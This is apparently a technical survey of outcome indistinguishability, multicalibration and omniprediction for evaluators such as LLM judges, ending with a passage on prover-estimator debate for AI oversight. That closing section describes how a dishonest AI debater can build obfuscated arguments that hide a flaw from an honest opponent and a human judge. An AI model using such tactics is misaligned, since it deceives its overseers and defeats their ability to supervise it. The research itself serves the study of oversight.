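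One example is the distinguisher that outputs 1 on approved short answers and rejected long ones, where S₁ is the short answers and S₀ is the long ones. Against the constant evaluator, each group contributes 0.5 × 0.2 to the distinguisher's advantage, for the total of 0.20 shown in the table.

Turning a group into a distinguisher and then back into groups gives the original group and an empty one. The translation leaves the difficulty of the checks almost unchanged, because deciding whether an item is in S takes about as long as running the matching distinguisher. An auditor without the scores could in principle run all the checks by comparing the approval rate in human verdicts with the rate in drawn verdicts for each group.

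### Multicalibration: distinguishers that see the score

A distinguisher that sees the score can find errors that cancel out within a group. Suppose the graded evaluator instead gives half of the short answers 0.9 and the other half 0.5, depending on whether the number of letters is even or odd. Raters ignore this and approve 70% of both halves. The average score of short answers is still 0.7, so a distinguisher that sees only length and a verdict still has no advantage.

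A distinguisher that sees the score can output 1 on approved answers that scored 0.9. This happens with probability 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 on human verdicts and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 on drawn ones, an advantage of 0.05. If it also outputs 1 on rejected answers that scored 0.5, the advantage rises to 0.10, which is the evaluator's average error. An auditor who had the full text but no scores could find the same fault by counting letters, but only if she thought of that test.

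Multicalibration rules this evaluator out. It requires that, among the items in a group that share a score, the human approval rate is close to that score:

| Pr[y = 1 | x is in S and p(x) = v] − v | ≤ α for every group S in 𝒞 and every score v that isn't too rare in S

The definition ignores a score as too rare if less than a fraction α/k of the items in S receive it, where k is the number of different scores given to items in S. This exempts at most a fraction α of each group from the check. Without the exemption, nobody could learn a multicalibrated evaluator from a reasonable number of verdicts, because a handful of items is too few to estimate an approval rate well.

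Dwork and colleagues deliberately kept the permitted error from growing as the number of items with a given score shrinks. If it did grow in that way, an evaluator could pass without having learned anything by giving every item one of 1/α scores at random. Each score would cover about a fraction α of every group, so the permitted error would be close to 1.

The proof that multicalibration matches sample access reuses the argument for multiaccuracy. The items in a group S that receive score v also form a group, so multicalibration amounts to multiaccuracy on these smaller groups. A distinguisher must see the score to tell which of them an item belongs to. To keep the number of smaller groups finite, Dwork and colleagues first round the scores to a grid with m bins, which moves no score by more than 1/(2m).

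They then build one distinguisher for each group S and each score u on the grid. It outputs 1 when the item is in S, has the score u and receives an approval. Its advantage is the share of all items that are in S and have the score u, times the calibration error on those items. Unless the intersection of S and u is exempt, this share is at least αγ/m, where γ is again the size of the smallest group. So if every advantage is at most α²γ/m, the calibration error in each non-exempt intersection is at most α²γ/m divided by αγ/m, which is α.

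With α = 0.1, ten score levels, and groups that each contain half of the population, this requires a tolerance of only 0.0005.

In the other direction, a distinguisher D defines one group for each score u and each verdict b, namely the items on which D outputs 1 when it receives u and b. Intersect each group with the items that actually score u. D's advantage is at most the sum, over all these intersections, of the share of items times the calibration error. The sum splits into two parts:

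- In the intersections that are not exempt, the calibration error is at most α. For each of the two verdicts the shares add up to at most 1, so this part is at most 2α.
- In the exempt intersections, the error could be as large as 1, but each has a share below α/m and there are at most m for each verdict. This part is also at most 2α.

The total is 4α, so multicalibration at ε/4 guarantees indistinguishability at ε. This direction loses only a factor of four, while the reverse loses a factor that depends on the size of the smallest group and the number of scores. Two corresponding classes can therefore need very different tolerances. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) uses "outcome indistinguishability" only for the sample-access version, so a claim that an evaluator meets the standard may refer to that version alone.

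Ordinary calibration corresponds to outcome indistinguishability with distinguishers that see the score and the verdict but not the item. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) also expresses multicalibration as a form of indistinguishability. The joint distribution of group membership, score and verdict must look the same whether the verdicts come from humans or are sampled using the scores as probabilities.

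An evaluator can be calibrated overall and accurate on average in every group without being multicalibrated. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls this combination calibrated multiaccuracy. Suppose half of the answers are about mathematics and half about history, and in each subject the evaluator scores half of the answers 0.6 and half 0.4. In mathematics, 70% of the answers scored 0.6 are correct and 30% of those scored 0.4 are. In history, 50% are correct at either score. The evaluator is then calibrated over all the answers, and its average score in each subject matches the share of correct answers, but it is not calibrated within either subject.

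| Score | Humans approve, mathematics | Humans approve, history | Humans approve, both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% | 40% |

The evaluator is calibrated, as the last column shows. It is also multiaccurate, because the average score and the approval rate are both 50% in each subject. But in history, the answers with the lower score are approved more often. A distinguisher that outputs 1 on approved mathematics answers scored 0.6 has an advantage of 0.05 (0.25 × 0.8 against 0.25 × 0.6). A distinguisher that sees only the subject, or only the score, has no advantage.

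### One evaluator for many costs

Whether such faults matter depends partly on how people use the scores. Suppose a company must decide whether to show each chatbot answer. Showing an answer that the user rejects counts as a loss of 1, and withholding one that the user would have approved counts as a loss of w. Showing the answer has the lower expected loss when the probability of approval is above 1/(1 + w). An entertainment service might set w = 1 and show answers that score above 0.5, while a medical service might set w = 1/4 and require a score above 0.8.

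Developers normally train a separate model for each such cost. An omnipredictor is a single set of scores that serves all of them. A loss function ℓ(y, t) gives the cost of taking action t when the verdict turns out to be y, and k(v) is the cheapest action for someone who believes that the probability of approval is v. Let ℒ be a family of loss functions and 𝒞 a class of simple rules that choose an action directly from the item. The scores are an omnipredictor if, for every ℓ in ℒ and every rule c in 𝒞,

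average of ℓ(y, k(p(x))) ≤ average of ℓ(y, c(x)) + ε

Someone who acts as if the scores were the true probabilities then does about as well as the best rule in 𝒞 under their own loss function, even if nobody knew that loss function when training the evaluator. The true probabilities would give this guarantee for any family of losses. Gopalan and other co-authors had already shown that multicalibrated scores give it for all convex losses that don't change too sharply with the action.

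Gopalan and colleagues then found a more direct route through indistinguishability. They turn each loss and each rule into a distinguisher whose output is a number:

u(x, y, p(x)) = ℓ(y, c(x)) − ℓ(y, k(p(x)))

Let u be how much more loss the rule c incurs on an item than acting on the score would. An evaluator satisfies loss outcome indistinguishability if, for every loss ℓ and rule c, the average of u differs by at most ε between human verdicts and verdicts drawn from the evaluator's scores.

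The proof that this gives an omnipredictor starts with drawn verdicts. The scores are the true probabilities of these verdicts by construction, so no rule can beat acting on the scores, and the average of u is at least 0. The average of u on human verdicts is therefore at least −ε, which is the inequality above.

Gopalan and colleagues also work out what an evaluator needs in order to satisfy the condition. They split it into two parts, which together are enough. The cost of following a rule c has to be about the same on human and drawn verdicts, and so does the cost of acting on the scores. Both parts depend on how much the verdict matters for a given action:

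∂ℓ(t) = ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t)

If the action t doesn't depend on the verdict, switching from drawn to human verdicts changes the average loss by the average of (y − p(x)) · ∂ℓ(t). When t comes from the score, this change is a weighted calibration error, which ordinary calibration keeps small. When t comes from a rule c, it is a multiaccuracy error, with ∂ℓ(c(x)) in place of group membership. So one evaluator works for every loss in ℒ if it is calibrated and is multiaccurate for the functions ∂ℓ(c(x)) given by all the losses and rules.

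How demanding that is depends on the losses:

- For rules with only two possible outputs, such as "show short answers and withhold long ones", calibration and multiaccuracy on the groups behind the rules are enough for every bounded loss.
- For the losses used in linear and logistic regression, ∂ℓ(t) is a straight-line function of t, so multiaccuracy for the rules themselves is enough.
- For other losses that change gradually with the action, convex or not, the evaluator must be accurate on average wherever a rule's output falls in a given narrow interval.

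For squared error, which is one of the regression losses, the condition is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The average squared distance from the truth to a rule equals the average squared distance from the truth to the evaluator plus the average squared distance from the evaluator to the rule. In the hidden-feature example, the true probabilities are 0 and 1. Their average squared distance is 0.25 from the rule "always 0.5" and 0.21 from the graded evaluator, and the graded evaluator's average squared distance from the rule is 0.04.

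The mathematics and history evaluator shows the limits of this guarantee. However errors are weighted, acting on its scores is at least as good as following any rule that uses only the subject. With w = 1, acting on the scores leads to the wrong choice for 40% of answers, compared with 50% for the best such rule. But in history alone, it leads to the wrong choice for 60% of answers, which is worse than flipping a coin. A company that cared about history would want multicalibration, which requires the scores to be calibrated within each subject.

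Even full multicalibration doesn't guarantee loss outcome indistinguishability. Gopalan and colleagues construct an exactly multicalibrated predictor that fails for the fourth-power loss at any tolerance below 4/9. Multicalibration is equivalent to a form of outcome indistinguishability only for particular pairings of group collections and distinguisher classes. The fourth-power loss produces distinguishers that depend on the cube of a rule's output, and multicalibration for the rules themselves doesn't cover those.

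In preliminary experiments, a predictor with calibrated multiaccuracy was always competitive with the best linear model trained for each of several common losses, and sometimes beat it. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) extends the theory to more than two outcomes and to losses that depend on the individual case.

### What later work says is necessary

These results all give sufficient conditions. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) asked which conditions are also necessary, and got opposite answers for omniprediction and loss outcome indistinguishability.

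An omnipredictor's average score doesn't need to match the human approval rate. The proof starts from the fact that moving a score towards the true probability never makes decisions based on it worse. An omnipredictor therefore remains one if some of its scores move towards the true probabilities and the rest stay the same. If those moves are all upward or all downward, the average moves away from the human approval rate.

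An evaluator can be good for decisions but still estimate poorly how often people approve, as the hidden-feature example shows. Start with the graded evaluator and raise the score of every correct answer to 1, but leave the incorrect ones at 0.7 and 0.3. The new scores still do at least as well as any rule based on length. However, their average is now 0.71, while humans approve half of the answers, so a distinguisher that outputs 1 on approval has an advantage of 0.21. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that the gap can reach at least 0.25 whenever the verdicts follow a pattern that no rule in the class can predict.

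Loss outcome indistinguishability, by contrast, does require a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. The proof needs a neutral action, one whose loss doesn't depend on the verdict. In the company's case, this could be sending the answer to a human reviewer for a fixed fee. The calibration part comes from comparing this action with acting on the scores. Always taking the neutral action gives the same average loss on human and drawn verdicts, so the average loss from acting on the scores must also be the same on both to within α, the tolerance of the loss condition. The multiaccuracy part follows because any other rule's average loss can then differ by at most 2α between the two. Squared error and log loss both have a neutral action, predicting 1/2, and a small adjustment gives most other losses one.

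Most known methods for building omnipredictors work by achieving some form of multicalibration or calibrated multiaccuracy. Omniprediction requires neither, so Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that these methods may do more than necessary.

Researchers have also worked out how many human verdicts it takes to learn each condition. In the rates below, ε is the permitted error, and constants and logarithms are left out. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) puts ordinary calibration at 1/ε² and multicalibration at about 1/ε³, unless the number of groups is very small. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) settle the case in between at 1/ε^2.5 for collections of groups that aren't too large. At ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 verdicts for calibration, 1,000,000 for multicalibration and 100,000 for the case in between. The constants could change all three figures considerably,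 so only the growth rates are reliable.

Before this result, nobody had shown that calibrated multiaccuracy takes fewer verdicts than multicalibration. The lower rate depends on letting the evaluator use randomness in its scores. The evaluator must round its raw scores to a grid so that enough items share each value, but always rounding to the nearest point shifts the scores systematically. Lu and colleagues round at random instead. On a grid of tenths, a raw score of 0.73 would become 0.8 with probability 0.3 and 0.7 otherwise, so its average stays at 0.73 and no group's average changes. They also space the grid unevenly so that most of the remaining calibration errors cancel between neighbouring points. An evaluator that must always give the same item the same score needs about 1/ε^2.67 verdicts, or roughly 215,000 at ε = 0.01. Randomness gives no such reduction for multicalibration.

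These comparisons also depend on how one measures calibration. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) proves lower bounds on the difficulty of calibrated multiaccuracy, which suggest that using it to reach omniprediction takes more verdicts than necessary. The usual measure of calibration error is the average absolute gap between each score and the approval rate at that score. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that the extra verdicts are needed because of this measure. Combining multiaccuracy with calibration under a weaker measure, which counts only miscalibration that could change the loss from a decision, is enough for loss outcome indistinguishability and takes no more verdicts than omniprediction itself.

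## How an indistinguishable evaluator is built, and what it costs

Dwork, Kim and their co-authors build an evaluator by repeated correction. The builder starts with a score of 0.5 for every item and checks whether any distinguisher in the class has an advantage above ε. If one does, the builder uses it to find where the scores are wrong and in which direction, corrects them, and checks again. Once no distinguisher does, the evaluator meets the standard by definition.

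The same procedure works at every access level and always stops after on the order of 1/ε² corrections. The access levels differ in how large the finished evaluator can become.

### One round of correction

Let Δ be the distinguisher's advantage with its sign kept:

Δ = Pr[D(x, y) = 1] − Pr[D(x, ỹ) = 1]

If Δ is above ε or below −ε, the builder changes the scores to

new p(x) = p(x) + Δ · g(x), where g(x) = D(x, 1) − D(x, 0)

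and moves any score that falls outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end. The function g is 1 on items where D outputs 1 only for an approval, −1 where D outputs 1 only for a rejection, and 0 where the verdict makes no difference to D. The scores therefore change only on items where D responds to the verdict.

In the worked population, the distinguisher "long and approved" has an advantage of 0.10 when every score is 0.5. It outputs 1 less often on human verdicts than on drawn ones, so Δ is −0.10. The correction lowers the score of long answers from 0.5 to 0.4 and doesn't change the score of short ones. The table continues from there with ε = 0.05. Its last column gives the average squared distance between the scores and the true approval probabilities, which are assumed to be 0.7 for every short answer and 0.3 for every long one.

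| Distinguisher used | Δ | New score for short / long | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Long and approved | −0.10 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.025 |
| Short and approved | +0.10 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Short and approved, or long and rejected | +0.10 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0 |

If the builder had used the last distinguisher first, its advantage would have been 0.20 and one correction would have been enough. Without that distinguisher in the class, the procedure would have stopped at 0.6 and 0.4, where the other two distinguishers each have an advantage of exactly 0.05.

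### Why the corrections come to an end

The proof tracks the average squared distance in the last column. The builder can't calculate this distance because the true probabilities p*(x) are unknown, but the proof only needs to show that every correction reduces it by at least a fixed amount.

As the previous section showed, Δ equals the average of (p*(x) − p(x)) · g(x). After a correction, the average squared distance is

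average of (p* − p − Δg)² = average of (p* − p)² − 2Δ · average of (p* − p)g + Δ² · average of g²

The middle term on the right equals −2Δ². The last term is at most Δ², because g² never exceeds 1. The distance therefore falls by at least Δ², which is more than ε². Moving a score back into the range from 0 to 1 can only bring it closer to the true probability, which also lies in that range.

When every score starts at 0.5, the average squared distance is at most 0.25. Since it can't fall below zero, there are fewer than 1/(4ε²) corrections, or fewer than 100 at ε = 0.05 and fewer than 2,500 at ε = 0.01. In the first correction in the table, g² averages 0.5, so the distance falls by 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015, from 0.04 to 0.025. Dwork and colleagues move the scores half as far, which would take long answers from 0.5 to 0.45. Each correction then reduces the distance by at least 3Δ²/4, and the limit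 becomes 1/(3ε²).

The limit on corrections also holds if the builder later learns more about the items. Suppose an evaluator has seen only the length of each answer, and it fails once someone adds a fact-checker's results and distinguishers that use them. The builder can continue from the existing scores, and the old and new corrections together still number fewer than 1/(4ε²), provided that p* is the probabilities given all the information that is ever added.

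### Distinguishers that query the evaluator

With oracle access, the construction seems circular. The builder needs the distinguishers to produce the evaluator, but the distinguishers need an evaluator to query.

In each round, the builder lets the distinguishers query the current version of the evaluator. If none has an advantage above ε, that version passes and the builder can stop. Otherwise the builder corrects the scores as before. The correction changes the answers to future queries, so a distinguisher may behave quite differently in the next round. The proof still holds because the true probabilities stay the same and each correction moves the scores closer to them.

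The finished evaluator must calculate those corrections each time it scores an item. If a correction came from a distinguisher that queries the evaluator, the finished evaluator must also reproduce the answers an earlier version would have given to those queries.

### How large the evaluator becomes

Dwork and colleagues measure a circuit's size by its number of elementary logic gates. In the bounds below, s is the size of the largest distinguisher, q is the largest number of queries any distinguisher makes, and O(·) leaves out constant factors.

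| Access level | Limits on the distinguishers | Size of evaluator that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| No access or sample access | s gates | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle access | s gates and q queries | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | Size polynomial in the length of the item, d, and of the evaluator's code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

These bounds don't depend on how complicated the true probabilities are. Even if raters' verdicts followed a rule that no computer could evaluate in a lifetime, an evaluator of the stated size would still pass.

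At the first two levels, each correction adds two copies of a distinguisher, one for each possible verdict, and a little arithmetic. If a distinguisher has s gates, each correction adds at most 3s gates. At ε = 0.1 there are fewer than 25 corrections, so the evaluator is at most about 75 times as large as one distinguisher.

With oracle access, each copy of the distinguisher also needs a copy of the current evaluator for every query, since the queries can concern different items. The size after a correction is then at most

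3s + (2q + 1) · (size before)

With ten queries, each correction can multiply the size by 21, so after 25 corrections the worst-case bound is more than 10³³ times s. The procedure may stop much earlier, as it did in the worked population.

When distinguishers can read the evaluator's code, they may grow along with the evaluator, and each correction can raise the evaluator's size to a fixed power. If that power were 2, 25 corrections would raise the initial size to the power 2²⁵, an exponent of about 33 million. This growth happens because the distinguishers are allowed more time to study longer code. If they must stay the same size however long the code becomes, the bound on the evaluator's size is again O(s/ε²). If they may grow roughly with the square root of the code's length, the bound is O(s/ε⁴).

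Later work mostly confirms these bounds. Dwork and Tankala report that an evaluator which uses the distinguishers only as black boxes must, in the worst case, call them on the order of 1/ε² times. The 1/ε² part of the no-access bound therefore can't be improved without looking inside the distinguishers. They also note that every known construction of a multicalibrated predictor has complexity greater than s/ε², and about s/ε⁴ under one common definition. This is consistent with the table because turning sample-access indistinguishability into multicalibration requires a much smaller tolerance.

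For code access, *Supersimulators* and its successor, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, leave the bound doubly exponential. They also explain why an evaluator can pass against distinguishers larger than itself. Earlier results seemed to rule this out because, for any fixed size, a slightly larger distinguisher can compute a pattern of verdicts that no evaluator of that size can match even roughly. Dwork and Tankala avoid this by choosing the size after the pattern of verdicts is fixed. They try increasing sizes, and whenever an evaluator fails against distinguishers much larger than itself, the next one is closer to the truth by order ε². That can happen only about 1/(3ε²) times, so one of the sizes must work.

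Dwork and Tankala's upper bound on the evaluator's size can be enormous. For distinguishers as large as the hundredth power of the evaluator's size, and ε = 0.1, the bound is n^(10³⁰⁰) gates, where n is the length of an item in bits.

### Why oracle access can be expensive

Dwork and colleagues use the problem of counting cliques to argue that much of the computation in the bound for oracle access is unavoidable, and not just the result of a wasteful construction. In a network of people, a clique is a set of people who all know each other.

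Large cliques are hard to count, but someone who can already count smaller ones has an easier task. The cliques of size j that include a person v correspond exactly to the cliques of size j − 1 among v's acquaintances. Adding these up over everyone in the network counts each clique of size j exactly j times:

j · (number of j-cliques) = sum over all people v of the number of (j − 1)-cliques among v's acquaintances

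For example, in a group of four people who all know each other, each person has three acquaintances, who form three pairs. Adding up the pairs for all four people gives 12, and dividing by 3 gives the four cliques of size three.

Dwork and colleagues construct a population in which each item is a network paired with a level. Each level has a clique size, and the correct verdict answers a yes-or-no question about the number of cliques of that size in the network. Each level also has one distinguisher, which outputs 1 if the item belongs to that level and the verdict is correct. The lowest-level distinguisher computes the correct verdict without querying the evaluator. Every other distinguisher computes it by querying the evaluator about the level below and combining the answers using the formula above.

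Suppose there are m levels, all equally common, and the tolerance is 1/(100m). When the verdicts are correct, the lowest-level distinguisher outputs 1 with probability 1/m. To pass, the evaluator must draw correct verdicts on at least 99% of the items at that level. Its answers are then reliable enough for the next distinguisher to use, which forces the evaluator to be right on most items at the second level, and so on. At the top level, the evaluator must solve a problem that none of the distinguishers could solve alone.

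Errors could still build up from one level to the next. To prevent this, the distinguishers use a method that Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum published in 2018. It reconstructs the count for any one network from the answers for a small number of random-looking networks, even if some of those answers are wrong.

Each distinguisher takes about n³ steps for a network of n people, while the evaluator needs nearly as long as the fastest method of counting the largest cliques. The proof assumes that counting k-cliques takes at least n^(αk) steps for some constant α > 0, even for randomized algorithms. Nobody has proved this, but a method whose exponent grew more slowly than k would refute a counting version of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems.

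Under this assumption, no general construction can keep the evaluator's computation within a fixed polynomial of the distinguishers' size and 1/ε. The exact amount of computation needed is still unknown, because the lower bound has an exponent of order 1/ε and the construction has one of order 1/ε².

The result applies only at small tolerances. The fastest known method for counting cliques of six takes about n^4.7 steps. If no faster method exists, the proof gives six distinguishers that each take about n³ steps and an evaluator that needs about n^4.7, but only at a tolerance of ε = 1/600. The result does not apply at ε = 0.05. It also concerns a population that Dwork and colleagues designed to be difficult, with verdicts that human raters could not give. If simple features largely determine what people approve, a small evaluator may pass even against distinguishers that can query it.

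Dwork and colleagues prove a second version from the weaker assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE. BPP contains the yes-or-no problems a computer can solve in polynomial time if it may use randomness and make occasional errors. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most researchers believe the two classes differ. If they are right, there is a population for which no polynomial-time evaluator passes against a certain collection of polynomial-time distinguishers. But under this weaker assumption, the tolerance must shrink as the items get longer, and the only known way to compute the correct verdicts takes exponential time.

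### The case for letting auditors query

Because of the clique result, Dwork and colleagues recommend that auditors of risk scores be able to query the program. In the clique population, a fairly small evaluator passes against every distinguisher of a given size that sees only the score of the sampled item. By the lower bound, the same evaluator must fail against some distinguisher of similar size that can make queries. An auditor with only past predictions could therefore approve an evaluator that an auditor with the same computing power and query access would reject.

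This shows that queries can matter a lot, but not how much they would matter in court. The clique auditor benefits from queries because the verdict on a large item follows from the verdicts on smaller ones. Proofs have this structure, and some long arguments may too. But a defendant's risk of reoffending doesn't follow from the risks in simpler cases. Dwork and colleagues don't give an example from criminal justice in which queries expose a flaw that an auditor would miss with only past predictions.

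Auditors also want query access for reasons that the theorem doesn't cover. An auditor might change a defendant's race in a file to see whether the score changes. The altered file has no recorded outcome, so a change in score doesn't by itself give the auditor an advantage as the definition uses the term, but it may still be good evidence of unfair treatment.

For audits of LLM judges, the construction also implies that code access includes query access only if the auditor can run the evaluator. An auditor who has a large model's weights but lacks the computing power to run it may learn less than one who can submit a few hundred answers and read the scores.

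### How many human verdicts it takes

The proof that the corrections eventually stop assumes that each distinguisher's advantage is known. In practice, the builder has to estimate it from human verdicts. Estimating every advantage to within a fraction of ε takes about log(|𝒟|)/ε² verdicts, where |𝒟| is the number of distinguishers. One set of verdicts of this size is enough to check a finished evaluator.

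Building one takes more. After the first correction, the scores depend on the verdicts already used, and estimates from the same verdicts could be misleading. The simplest remedy is to collect new verdicts for every round, which brings the total to about

log(|𝒟|/(βε)) / ε⁴

where β is the permitted probability of failure. For a million distinguishers, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.05, this comes to about 3 million verdicts, leaving out constants. A class with a million times as many distinguishers would need less than twice as many verdicts. The tolerance matters much more, since halving it multiplies the number by at least 16. Dwork and colleagues note that methods from differential privacy, which limit the influence of any single verdict, allow the builder to reuse verdicts and so collect fewer.

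The formula gives no useful answer for an infinite class, such as one with a distinguisher for every possible cut-off in length. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* replaces the logarithm with the fat-shattering dimension and proves a matching lower bound. These results apply to distinguishers that don't see the scores, and they assume nothing about the verdicts. The fat-shattering dimension is the largest number of items that the class can divide in every possible way, with some distinguisher responding clearly more strongly to one part than to the other. The class "longer than L words and approved" has a dimension of only 1, even if L can be any number. It can't single out the shorter of two answers, because the longer one passes every cut-off that the shorter one passes.

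Prior knowledge can further reduce the number of verdicts needed. Suppose the builder knows that raters reject every empty answer but knows nothing about how they judge non-empty ones. Distinguishers that respond only to empty answers then require no verdicts, while an equally rich class that responds only to non-empty answers may require many. The paper therefore measures the complexity of the distinguishers and the possible patterns of approval together. It also finds that far fewer verdicts can be enough when the true probabilities are known to belong to a given class than when the evaluator only has to match the best member of that class. In ordinary classification, the same measure of complexity governs the number of labels needed in both cases.

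After collecting the verdicts, the builder still has to find a successful distinguisher. The direct method tries every member of the class in every round, and for arbitrary classes probably no method is much faster. For well-structured classes, the builder can use ordinary machine learning. A distinguisher succeeds when its g(x) is correlated with y − p(x), the gap between the human verdict and the score, so the builder can train a model to predict that gap and use the result as the next correction.

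Ordinary training may already achieve some of this. Dwork and Tankala describe a related result for neural networks trained to minimise squared error. If training finds the best network of a given size, that network is multicalibrated, except at a limited number of sizes. The reasoning resembles the proof for corrections, because accuracy can't improve substantially with every increase in size.

### Verdicts that arrive one at a time

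The construction so far assumes a fixed population and yes-or-no verdicts. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops both assumptions. In each round t, its program receives a description x_t of an item and outputs a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, along with a summary p_t of that distribution. It then receives the actual outcome y_t. The items and outcomes can be chosen in any way, even by an adversary trying to make the program fail.

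After T rounds, a distinguisher f, which may output any number, has the gap

| sum over t of f(x_t, p_t, y_t) − sum over t of the average of f(x_t, p_t, ỹ_t) |

where ỹ_t is an outcome drawn from the announced distribution. (Both sums also average over the program's own randomness.) Farina and Perdomo prove that the gap grows no faster than √T, so the gap per round shrinks like 1/√T. A gap of order √T would arise by chance even if every outcome really came from the announced distribution, and no method can guarantee a slower rate of growth.

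The program uses defensive forecasting, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005. The method treats prediction as a game against whoever chooses the outcomes. The program tracks how past outcomes have differed from its forecasts and chooses the next forecast so that no outcome can add much to the accumulated errors.

Earlier methods either handled only yes-or-no outcomes or had to go through the distinguishers one by one. Farina and Perdomo's program handles certain infinite classes, and its running time in round t grows only logarithmically with t and polynomially with the number of possible outcomes. In one of their examples, predicting the next word in a text, the distinguishers are all the linear functions of a numerical representation of the preceding text. If the representation and the function's weights each have length at most 1, the gap per round after T words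 is at most 4/√T, which is 0.04 after 10,000 words and 0.004 after a million.

When outcomes fall into a limited number of categories, such as grades from 1 to 5, the distinguishers may use the whole announced distribution. When outcomes are lists of numbers, they see only the averages and how the numbers vary together. In an example about daily rainfall in the 50 American states, the forecasts must get each state's average right and also reflect that a storm in Massachusetts often reaches Rhode Island. The same method could apply to raters who score each answer for accuracy, clarity and tone. Whether outcomes are categories or lists, the distinguishers cannot query the program about other items.

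The guarantee still holds if raters' standards change, but only over the whole sequence of rounds. Suppose raters approve 70% of answers in the first 5,000 rounds and 30% in the next 5,000. A constant forecast of 0.5 matches the overall approval rate, so a distinguisher that only counts approvals would detect no difference between forecasts and outcomes. To make the forecasts follow the change, the class must include distinguishers that use the date.

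The program also needs to see the outcome after every forecast. An evaluator built this way would need a human verdict on every item it scores, so automation would save nothing. If the company stops collecting verdicts, the guarantee covers later items only under some further assumption, such as that they resemble the earlier ones.

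## A proof that uses the standard: debate with an estimator

Prover-estimator debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge. An estimator's probabilities replace nearly all the human verdicts, and a person judges one small claim at the end. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the method in June 2025. In July 2026 they and three new co-authors revised the paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, to correct an error in its main theorem. The proof relies on outcome indistinguishability, with the estimator's opponent in the debate as the distinguisher.

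### A flaw that nobody can find

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Two systems argue about an answer, and a person decides who won. The debaters keep the person's task small by narrowing the dispute. Suppose one system writes a long change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, the author traces through it, and the reviewer objects to a step that calls a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company runs, which a person can settle without reading the program.

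The saving can be large. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of debate, considers an AI system that reasons in steps too complicated for a person to judge. If there are a thousand such steps and each takes a thousand simpler ones to explain, the full explanation has a million steps, while debaters who expand only the step they disagree about write two thousand steps.

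This works only if the honest debater can tell which step is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people, many about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often split a false claim so that both sides knew there was a flaw somewhere but neither knew where. They call this an obfuscated argument.

The paper's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that a quick test shows is composite, although nobody knows its factors. To argue that it is prime, a dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one claim is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which could factor the number. As the debate continues, the ranges get narrower, and almost every range examined contains no factor.

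Barnes and Christiano also describe a general strategy for a dishonest debater. He picks a subclaim that would support his answer if everyone accepted it, and that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. He argues for the subclaim and repeats the procedure. After many rounds, he is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

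A judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two physics questions, each had about 30 statements with less than half of the argument expanded. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a final statement. A dishonest opponent can also claim that an honest argument must contain an error somewhere, and the judge then sees much the same thing as when the argument is dishonest.

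In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem by making a debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent then only has to point to a faulty step. But this loses the reduction in work, because the debaters again have to write a million steps.

### The protocol

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires the opponent to locate the flaw. The prover answers a question and splits its argument into subclaims, as before. The estimator only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the prover has to find a mistake in those probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

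1. The prover answers the question yes or no. The estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high. It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to each of the 2^q possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination using these probabilities and works out what it implies for the current claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
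5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.

After d rounds of splitting, a person judges the current claim directly. The prover supplies the evidence the person needs, but it doesn't see the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust the evidence to suit the argument.

The prover's reward in each round is

weight × direction × (conclusion − earlier probability)

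The direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The conclusion is 1 or 0, and it comes from the drawn combination, except in the last round, when it comes from the person. The prover also earns a small reward at the start if its answer matches a yes or no drawn from the estimator's first probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The weights grow by a constant factor ρ from one stage to the next and reach 1 when the person judges.

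Suppose the prover claims that most of 12 trials show that a drug works, and 8 of them do. One round splits the claim into 12 subclaims, one for each trial. With ρ = 4, the weights are 1/16 at the start, 1/4 in that round and 1 at the end.

An honest estimator agrees with the prover, who receives a reward of 1/16. A dishonest estimator can reduce that reward by giving the claim a probability of only 0.2, but it must then also give probabilities for the trials. To stay consistent, it can deny two randomly chosen favourable trials with probability 0.8, which leaves a tie of six against six. Each favourable trial then gets a probability of 0.8 of being favourable. The prover picks one of them and says that 0.8 is too low, and the person reads the trial and confirms that it is favourable. The table gives the prover's average rewards.

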